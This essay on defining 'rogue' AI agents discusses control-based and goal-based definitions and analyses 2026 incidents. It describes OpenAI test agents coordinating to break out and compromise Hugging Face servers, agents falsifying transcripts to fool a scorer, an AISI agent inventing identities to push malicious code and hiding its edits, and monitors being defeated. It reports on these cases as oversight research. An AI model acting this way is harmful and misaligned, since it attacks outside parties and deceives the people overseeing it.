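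Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, grade loss of control by its consequences. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees, based on *severity* (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

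- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between the first two is at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is an American government threshold from 2011 for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. To place the scenarios on a graph, Stix and colleagues converted dollars into a score out of 100:

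score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The constant is $550 trillion, the value at the top of the scale, where they place extinction. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62.

The graph is less informative than the three definitions. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for severity and persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both. The 12 points therefore cannot show whether the most harmful events are also the hardest to interrupt. The least costly scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71, so none of the 12 is a deviation. Published scenarios are mostly about catastrophes, and a third of these end in extinction.

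The three degrees also do not specify who controls the agent. An abandoned agent that sends outdated payment reminders would be a minor deviation even if its owners had lost all control of it, while an agent that obeys its operator perfectly could do billions of dollars of damage on command. Grading by harm is useful to regulators, who have limited staff and cannot treat every disobedient chatbot as an emergency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence and warns that overestimating the risk could divert attention from more immediate and measurable harms.

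### An operator who does not look

The most common hard case is probably an owner who has stopped reading the agent's log. *Signals in the Noise*, a study by a team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. People check the agent's work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The study draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, investigation and AI safety. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners recognise the pattern, but they cannot establish how common it is.

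Requiring approvals is only a partial remedy. Feng and colleagues say the unsolved problems of the approver role include "rubber stamping" and the possibility that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also conclude that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a user's simple approval first.

The inattentive owner is still a responsible party under the working definition, which depends on what a party can do. People would blame the owner for negligence because the owner could have looked. But "can observe" has to mean more than that a log exists somewhere. A reasonable test is whether the owner would learn of a serious fault while stopping the agent could still help. An overdraft alert or a complaint from an angry supplier would be enough. If the agent's mistakes harm only strangers who don't know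 whom to contact, the owner's ability to stop the agent doesn't protect them.

### A criminal in full control

Suppose instead that a fraudster runs a copy of the bookkeeping agent to send false invoices. The fraudster reads every reply, improves the wording and can turn the agent off at will. The agent does exactly what the fraudster wants, and may be under closer control than the joinery firm's agent was. But the fraudster has hidden their identity, so no victim or court can hold them to account.

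Accountability is also a matter of degree. A fraudster is more accountable if the police can identify them. An intelligence service might answer to its own government for an agent that attacks foreign companies, while those companies have no means of redress. The term "responsible party" doesn't specify who must be able to hold that party to account, so the victims' courts and the operator's own government could reasonably disagree about whether such an agent has one.

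The criminal's agent may also end up outside anyone's control. The Singapore document warns that people might deliberately release highly agentic AI systems. If a fraudster releases an agent and destroys the only means of stopping it, the fraudster can no longer control it either.

### Rogue deployments

An agent can escape its developer's notice without leaving the developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concerned a "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

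METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. However, METR reported that it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

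The main uncertainty is whether the companies would notice. In one exercise, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the plan almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and inferred from this that defeating the monitors would be very hard for them.

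A company with an undiscovered rogue deployment resembles the owner who doesn't read the log, since both could stop an agent if they knew they should. But the owner only has to open a file they already know about, whereas the company has to discover that the agents exist. Until then it cannot observe or correct them, and its ability to cut the power is of little use. It is therefore reasonable to call such agents rogue until they are discovered, even though their developer owns every machine they run on. The same reasoning would also apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for the period when no human knew what they were doing.

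On this view, an agent can become rogue or stop being rogue without moving or changing. When the company finds the agents and can shut them down, they have a responsible party again. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, control was never lost, because regaining it was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

### Seeing an uncontrolled agent from outside

Other people might be able to detect an agent that its developer cannot see. *Signals in the Noise* examines this possibility with the Diamond Model, which security analysts use to describe an attack in terms of the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. The method suits an agent whose reasoning may be obscure, because it starts from what analysts can detect and works with incomplete information. The study applies it to two kinds of uncontrolled agent, which differ in the powers people lose over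 them.

In the first threat model, a power-seeking agent leaves its developer's systems and gathers computing power and money. It has no ideology or associates for investigators to study, but they could at first trace it to the laboratory that built it, its training and the setting in which it was deployed. Tracing it would become harder as it acquired its own infrastructure. People would therefore lose the power to stop the agent before accountability faded.

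The second threat model, "institutional compromise", involves no escape. In the study's hypothetical example, a defence ministry gives an agent authority over military supplies. The agent pursues efficiency, reroutes stock according to its own assessments and gives plausible explanations when anyone asks. Everybody knows whose system it is, so accountability is intact, but it is hard to recognise that anything is wrong before the ministry depends on the agent too heavily to override it. According to *Signals in the Noise*, AI systems already have the capabilities this model requires, and institutions should make it their first priority for monitoring.

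The study lists 12 traces that an outsider might look for. Two rank high for both feasibility and value: user-published transcripts of an AI system behaving manipulatively or ignoring instructions, and work that is far more thorough or sophisticated than the task required. Unexpected copying across computer networks would be equally valuable, but outsiders can seldom see it unless regulators give them access to private data. It is therefore easier for the public to observe misbehaviour by agents that still have users than to observe an agent that has none. When the study was finished in June 2026, its methods were untested because no real case had been confirmed.

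### Two readings of the definition

The phrase "outside any responsible party's control" has two readings. On the narrow reading, nobody controls the agent. This includes the bookkeeping agent that outlives its company, an agent that nobody can stop, and a rogue deployment that nobody has noticed. It excludes the fraudster's agent, because the fraudster controls it. *Signals in the Noise* adopts this reading when it excludes AI systems that people direct to cause harm. The safety report's phrase "anyone's control" has the same effect. The report allows that a person might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that such control is undesirable, but the system would also have to end up outside that person's control.

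On the wide reading, an agent is outside anyone's control if nobody accountable controls it. This covers every case on the narrow reading, plus agents whose operators are anonymous or beyond the law's reach. The wide reading follows more directly from the working definition, in which a responsible party must be both able to control the agent and answerable for it. The fraudster's agent is rogue by that definition even while it obeys every instruction.

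The readings suit different purposes. A threat model that treats the agent itself as the actor needs the narrow one, because the fraudster has human motives and weaknesses. Police can deter, bargain with or arrest the fraudster, and any of these might end the agent's activity, but none of them works on an agent without an operator. The distinction matters much less at first to a cloud host that finds an unexplained agent on its servers, because the host has nobody to call in either case and must decide by itself whether to shut the agent down.

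An agent can also move from one category to the other. If the police arrest the fraudster but never find the server, the agent may keep sending invoices, and it is then rogue on both readings.

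## Whether a rogue agent must have misaligned goals

Under the working definition, an agent that nobody can stop is rogue even if it never does anything its makers would object to. Many people instead use the word for an agent that pursues the wrong goals. The incidents of July and August 2026 started a public argument over which meaning fits, and the organisations involved have published enough detail to test both.

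### The case for each definition

Under the goal definition, an agent is rogue because it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and loss of control follows. The argument for putting goals first is that an off-switch, a log or an approval button works reliably only on an agent that does not act against it. An agent with unintended goals has a reason to get around these controls, because people who discover such goals will try to correct them. Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument about power-seeking in 2023, and Bengio's warning that year also depended on what goals a system had. An agent with the right goals would presumably let its operator regain control if it were lost. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* applies this reasoning to the summer's events and argues that models will get harder to monitor and contain as they become more powerful, so safety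 will depend on whether a model takes the opportunities it gets.

Under the control definition, an agent is rogue if nobody responsible can direct or stop it, whatever it is trying to do. This definition's main advantage is that people can check whether it applies. Nobody can reliably determine a model's goals from its weights. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens says it is still an open challenge to guarantee that a model will always act in line with human preferences. Finding out whether somebody can shut down a server is much easier. Harm also continues until somebody stops the agent, and a hospital that has lost its records is little better off if the agent was trying to be useful.

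Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), he describes an uncontrolled agent running on hardware its developer can't reach. Either the agent pays for the service itself, or the people paying don't know it is there. Aguirre supposes the agent got there by bending rules to accomplish its goals, but his point that nobody could then unplug it would hold even if those goals were harmless.

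### Four combinations

An agent's goals may or may not be the intended ones, and somebody responsible may or may not control it. This gives four combinations.

| | Somebody responsible can direct and stop it | Nobody responsible can direct or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **It pursues what its makers intended** | The bookkeeping agent whose owner reads the log. Not rogue by either definition. | The bookkeeping agent that still sends payment reminders after everyone has left. Rogue by control only. |
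| **It pursues something else** | The bookkeeping agent that cancels the workshop's insurance to cut costs, until the owner reverses it. Rogue by goals only. | An agent that moves the firm's money to pay for servers nobody can find. Rogue by both definitions. |

The definitions differ most clearly on the abandoned agent. It counts as rogue under the control definition but not under the goal definition, because it still sends the reminders its owner told it to send, in the wording its owner approved. Someone who prefers the goal definition could answer that the owner would have wanted the reminders to stop when the firm closed, so the agent no longer does what its makers intended. But owners have countless wishes they never state. If failing to meet any one of them counted as having a misaligned goal, every bug would count too, and the goal definition would no longer distinguish misaligned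 goals from ordinary malfunctions.

Some cases do not fit clearly into one cell. Fortune reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop. She could see what the agent was doing but could not correct it with instructions. Whether she controlled it depends on whether she could stop it another way, such as by closing the program, and on how many emails she would lose first.

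The goal definition must also specify whose intentions matter. The model's developer, the software company and the joinery firm may intend different things. A fraudster who runs the bookkeeping agent intends it to send false invoices, which the model's developer forbids. Mickens raises the same problem on a larger scale when he asks who decides what counts as misaligned, and whether those people should work for American companies or for governments, and in which countries.

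The word "goal" is ambiguous too. Suppose the owner asks the bookkeeping agent to make the accounts balance by Friday, and the agent alters a payment record to make the totals match. On a narrow reading, the agent had the intended goal, balanced accounts, but used a bad method. On a broad reading, the owner's goal was accurate accounts produced within certain limits, so the agent did not have the intended goal. Much of the disagreement about the 2026 incidents comes from this difference.

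### What OpenAI's agents did

The July break-in at Hugging Face grew out of events in May that were unrelated to hacking tests. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files, which it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. A few days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on the same server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

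In late June, agents gained administrator access to the package server, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

The tests used ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. However, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete this way. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

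METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

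On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

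### What the agents were after

An early account in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. After six days at OpenAI's offices, METR's investigators reached a different view. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, so they already had the answers. They didn't submit them because they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

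The evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which METR had a language model classify for 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model identified an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. It classified understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The ranking of the two motives is therefore plausible but uncertain.

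Whether these agents had misaligned goals depends on whether "goal" means the task OpenAI gave them or the purpose behind it. Their goal matched the task, because OpenAI told them to pass a test and they were trying to pass it. It did not match the purpose, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could exploit particular flaws, and a forged pass would not have measured that. OpenAI's descriptions give some support to each reading. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the actions an unintended byproduct of attempts to solve the evaluation, while in the accompanying blog post it says that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

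Some of the behaviour is hard to explain even as an attempt to pass. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and several ran experiments that could end their own runs so that others would learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to finish early after others urged it to make the sacrifice, partly because it had already seen a forged flag and thought it would probably fail anyway. OpenAI had not given these agents the task of helping the group. This behaviour is the best evidence in this case that the agents had a goal that came from their training or from one another, though OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

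There is less evidence that agents hide from people to pursue their own ends, which is the more frightening version of the goal definition. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. But where agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, although it could not rule out that its searches had missed stronger examples.

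The way the agents left their test environment still supports the claim that loss of control can follow from unintended goals. None of the tasks in May or July called for escape. A fairly mundane goal led the agents outside, because something they needed seemed to be there. Hendrycks and colleagues expected power-seeking to arise in this way.

### The AISI runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month and disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one evaluation in which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

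Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs, and about one in five of those went wrong. That rate is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused the public messages, accounts and instructions it left.

In the most serious sequence, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code. After somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

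The case differs from the Hugging Face incident in two ways that affect the goal definition. First, the agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. Second, AISI had not told them to avoid using that access against real people or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). It had assumed that models with safety training would not need such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

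The AISI agents therefore did not break explicit limits in their task, but Transformer argues that they broke general ones. Anthropic's published principles for Claude tell it basically never to lie or actively deceive, and OpenAI's include a similar rule against lying and covertly pursuing goals. If a maker's intentions include such principles, the AISI agents acted against those intentions.

It is also unclear whether the agent treated the events as real. Transformer points out that at one stage the agent continued after recognising that it was on the "real GitHub", the website hosting the project. AISI calls the evidence mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions had real effects. An agent that mistakes a real person for part of a simulation may have acceptable goals but a false picture of its situation. The control definition does not depend on what the agent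 believed, because the maintainer received the malicious code either way.

### How well people controlled them

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had acted against strangers for up to three days without anyone at AISI knowing. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time.

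OpenAI took longer. Its agents had reached the internet by 8 July, but it did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out and announced the intrusion. A useful test of control is whether the operator would learn of a serious fault while stopping the agent could still help. AISI passed this test narrowly, with help from a cautious maintainer. OpenAI failed it in the case of Hugging Face, even though it could have switched off the agents at any time. By the control definition, OpenAI's agents were rogue for about 12 days, and AISI's agents are a borderline case.

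OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the agents could have prevented a shutdown. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks some external process probably ended them, but does not know what it was. The attack then slowed, before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

But stopping the agents did not undo everything they had done. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts agents had created, and later rebuilt the affected systems. Control over a group of agents has to cover the accounts, messages and passwords they leave behind, because later agents may find them.

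The June activity is a harder case for the control definition. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The person on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents were arguably under control, because somebody responsible had observed them and could have stopped them. Yet they were doing much the same as the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. The definition covers cases where nobody could have intervened in time, but not cases where somebody could have intervened and made a poor decision.

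### The dispute over the word

Several critics think "rogue" is the wrong word for these events. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". In his view, the test environments were extremely lax, and the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on a risk council at OpenAI, considers the Hugging Face case an example of negligence, not of a highly capable AI going rogue.

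There is evidence for both. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and the unauthorised message board and internet access were available during part of that training, so training may have rewarded the behaviour that caused the trouble. As for negligence, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. But the agents got through partly by finding previously unknown flaws, so the security was not uniformly weak.

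But Misra's point does not refute the goal definition. Training produces whatever behaviour it rewards, and developers can reward behaviour they did not intend to. An agent that does exactly what it learned in training may therefore still pursue ends that would dismay its developers. The goal definition is concerned with this mismatch between what the developers intended and what the agent pursues.

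An agent can also be rogue when its operator was negligent, because negligence is a fault in the operator. Newport argues that if somebody strapped a weed-cutter to a dog and the dog jumped the fence and damaged cars, nobody would say the dog had gone rogue. They would blame the person who attached a dangerous tool to an unpredictable animal. This is persuasive about blame, but the dog would still be loose and somebody would have to catch it. On the control definition, the dog is rogue because it is loose, regardless of who is responsible for the damage.

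The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" on political grounds. He argues that it implies an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and so excuses companies for what they failed to prohibit. He is writing about incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents got into government databases while collecting information. He sees no sign that OpenAI had told those agents not to hack, and if it hadn't, its instructions were at fault.

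The Hugging Face agents don't fit his description. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one target. METR also searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often recorded that what they were doing was unintended. It found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sample was too small to establish how many agents recorded this knowledge.

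A few agents did hold back. One identified the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a compromised account because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. The agents evidently considered limits in their reasoning, but this seldom changed what they did.

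Higgins's worry about responsibility is still reasonable. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and hard to control when it causes spectacular harm, but as only a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". In the same article, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that companies should answer for harm their agents do, intended or not. If the law took that view, a company could not escape responsibility by calling its agent rogue.

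The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) offers the alternative term "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. It suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want. The term suits the Hugging Face agents well on the narrow reading of "goal", but it doesn't indicate whether anyone could stop them. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped together cases with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, while other companies had connected their tests to the internet by accident and AISI had done so deliberately. He says that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases, which is a failure of control whatever the agents' goals were.

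### Mental words for machines

The dispute reflects an older question about whether words such as "want", "know" and "deceive" apply to language models at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those projects produced striking stories of apes that seemed to converse in signs. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of them with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers.

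Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming: researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to models, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Mentalistic language, which describes a system in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, makes the first mistake easy. A reader who learns that a model "schemed" may assume the model had a settled intention, which the experiment never established.

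Some of the evidence from July is open to this criticism. METR's investigators quote agents that exclaim over discovering the message board or call an action altruistic. A language model trained on human writing would produce such phrases whether or not anything like excitement or altruism caused them. The investigators also used another language model to choose many of the examples.

The same evidence suggests a reply. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get past a check that did not exist, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that a scorer would inspect their transcripts. The way OpenAI's scoring software worked cannot explain their behaviour, since it would have accepted the flags they already had. It is hard to explain what they did without a word like "believed", and an investigator who refused to use one would have struggled to predict what they would do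 next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such language on these grounds, arguing that treating a system as having beliefs and desires is justified to the extent that it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

Dennett's defence covers "assumed" and "aimed at", because these words help predict specific behaviour. It gives less support to "excited", and very little to "rogue" when it implies rebellion, because the transcripts show agents that kept pursuing a passing score. Defining "rogue" as outside anyone's control avoids most of this difficulty, since a program can meet that definition without having any beliefs, as the Xerox worm did for one night.

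### Prevention and response

The goal definition is more useful before an incident. A developer that knows what goals its agents pursue, and why, can change the conditions that produce them. The findings from July and August suggest that impossible tasks are one such condition, and AISI now checks that its challenges can be solved by the intended route. That check would do little good if the agents had been seeking freedom for its own sake. OpenAI plans to change how it trains and audits its models, and those changes also depend on diagnosing what went wrong with the models' goals. An agent that passes every shutdown test but would evade its operators at the first opportunity is not yet rogue by the control definition, but its developer should want to find it before it becomes rogue.

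During an incident, the control definition is more useful. Hugging Face cut off the attackers a week before OpenAI identified them as its own agents, and more than six weeks before METR published an account of the agents' goals. To do so, it needed to know which credentials to cancel and which machines to isolate. If it had waited to find out whether the agents were malicious, overzealous or confused about their test, the agents would have kept their access longer.

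The division is not exact, because controls also prevent incidents. Network restrictions could have stopped both the OpenAI and the AISI agents at the start, and AISI now holds that good containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. Knowing the agents' goals can also help responders, for example in predicting what the agents are likely to attack next.

As The Indian Express explains, the remedy for an incident depends on its diagnosis. Developers need better security if containment was weak, and better alignment if objectives were badly specified. The case for slowing AI development becomes much stronger if agents begin to defeat serious attempts to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think the 2026 incidents are evidence of that, since the agents were still working on assigned tasks and people could intervene. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face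 attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, is more alarmed and calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. The July record is compatible with both views. The agents overcame several security measures, but Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and OpenAI was able to stop them once it recognised on 20 July what they had done.

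## Escaped, released, abandoned and open-weight agents

Agents lose their responsible parties in different ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company meant to keep in place. The joinery firm's bookkeeping agent got past nothing when the software company failed and everyone forgot about it. Rogue agents fall roughly into four kinds, according to what happened to control:

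- An *escaped* agent broke control that somebody was trying to keep.
- A *released* agent runs free because somebody gave up control on purpose. For example, a dismissed programmer might start a copy of the bookkeeping agent on a rented server, pay a year's rent in advance and destroy the passwords.
- An *abandoned* agent kept running while control lapsed. Nobody broke anything, and nobody decided to let go.
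- An *open-weight-derived* agent runs on a copy of published weights, and the model's developer never had control over that copy.

### Two questions in one list

"Escaped", "released" and "abandoned" describe how control of an agent ended, while "open-weight-derived" describes only where its weights came from and leaves open whether anyone has lost control. If the joinery firm downloads an open-weight model and runs its bookkeeping agent on a computer in the office, the model's developer can't stop the agent, but the firm's owner can shut it down. Hugging Face was in the same position when it used an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. Neither agent is rogue. An agent on open weights becomes rogue in the same ways as any other agent, when it breaks out, someone releases it, or everyone stops attending to it.

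A rogue agent may run on closed weights that are still on the developer's machines, closed weights that a thief, a leaker or the agent itself has copied elsewhere, or published weights.

| How control ended | Closed weights, still with the developer | Closed weights, copied out | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tried to keep it and failed (escaped) | OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for as long as OpenAI didn't know | No known case | Kimi K3 broke out of a test sandbox in August 2026; no known case of lasting escape |
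| Somebody gave it up on purpose (released) | ChaosGPT in 2023, but only in part | No known case | No known case |
| It lapsed while the agent kept running (abandoned) | No known case, though an agent called MJ Rathbun looked like one for six days in 2026 | No known case | No known case |

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence of absence in some categories than in others. A developer has reason to investigate if its weights leave its systems, and a large model is hard to copy elsewhere unnoticed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, from May 2026, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said that, as far as he knew, nobody had used locally run language models to spread copies outside a test. He was commenting on an experiment by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which some models copied weights and their supporting software to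 another computer. Palisade had instructed the models to do this and had deliberately planted security flaws in the network.

The bottom row is much weaker evidence because abandoned agents could exist undocumented. An abandoned agent may have no owner to report it and no victim who knows what it is.

### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In October 2026, Sourbut described four types of rogue activity, which help explain the top row. The first is breaking *in*, or gaining unauthorised access to a system through technical means or trickery. Sourbut treats this as an extension of ordinary cybercrime, which he estimates does trillions of dollars of damage a year. He still considers cybercrime "largely manageable", because much of defence is finding flaws at least as quickly as attackers do. The second type is breaking *out*, and the July attack involved both. He considers the other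 two types, full escape and insider infiltration, still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

An agent can break into other people's systems while its operator remains in control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a criminal's agent that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company. Its operator chose the range of targets, put three machines off limits, occasionally reviewed its progress and could tell it to stop. Like the fraudster's agent, this agent would be rogue only on the wide reading of the definition.

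Breaking out comes closer to escape, but it can be brief. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* notes that the July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. They took some computing power without being given it, but someone else was paying for every machine they used. A full escape would presumably need an arrangement that continues after the developer discovers it. Insider infiltration, by contrast, might not require the agent to leave, and METR's "rogue deployment" inside a developer is a similar idea. So Sourbut's types describe what an agent does, while the table describes what happened to the people who should be able to stop it.

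Headlines about AI escapes also cover cases in which no barrier was breached. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts that year's headlines into four failures and classes only the OpenAI case as one in which agents exploited weaknesses in their containment. The others are wrongly configured tests at Anthropic, a failure of trust between the coding tool Cursor and its host machine, and a controlled study with a decoy. According to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*, Irregular, a security laboratory that ran tests for both Anthropic and Meta, mistakenly configured them to give the models internet access. Models from both companies then got into outside systems.

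Those agents did not escape by the definition above, because nothing was confining them. But the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke out of a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing software) that AISI had published for other researchers. The model did not go on to attack anyone.

The distinction helps whoever has to repair the test environment, but it makes little difference to the victims. Anthropic's models breached three companies, and two of those companies found out only when Anthropic told them.

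### ChaosGPT and deliberate release

ChaosGPT, the 2023 agent instructed to destroy humanity, is the usual example of a released agent, but a weak one. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that a user of Auto-GPT also told it to establish global dominance and attain immortality. It researched weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and tried to recruit help. Futurism reports that another agent, running on GPT-3.5, answered that it stood for peace, and that ChaosGPT failed to persuade it to ignore its programming. When Vice wrote about the project, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

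ChaosGPT's failure shows how limited agents were in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what the same instructions would produce with a current model. The case is more useful as an example of an agent that chose its own steps while people could still shut it down. Its user gave it a destructive goal and told it to attain immortality, but could presumably have closed the program at any time. ChaosGPT ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, so OpenAI could also have closed the account it used.

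An agent could be completely released only if it could keep running without a sponsor. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, without needing ongoing human participation. The paper proposes three mechanisms for building one. The agent earns enough to cover its running costs, such as storage and API fees. It spends some of that income on new places to run, so that it doesn't depend on any one host. It also changes its own strategies, tools or code as its surroundings change.

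This definition describes an ability, so it doesn't determine whether a particular agent is rogue. The joinery firm could own a self-sovereign bookkeeping agent that pays its own bills while the owner keeps a working off-switch. The agent becomes released only when the owner gives up that off-switch.

Nobody knows how close such agents are. ITWeb argues that every ingredient is already for sale, including payment systems for machines and digital wallets that no administrator can switch off, so the remaining step is to buy them rather than do more research. But an agent can have all of these and still not earn enough to keep running. On iLands, a platform where agents have to pay for their own computing, 173 agents had gone dormant by September 2026 because they had run out of money, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. One called Wren offered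 a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. In late September it recorded that it had resources for five more days and had earned nothing so far. Another had spent two weeks trying to make its first $20.

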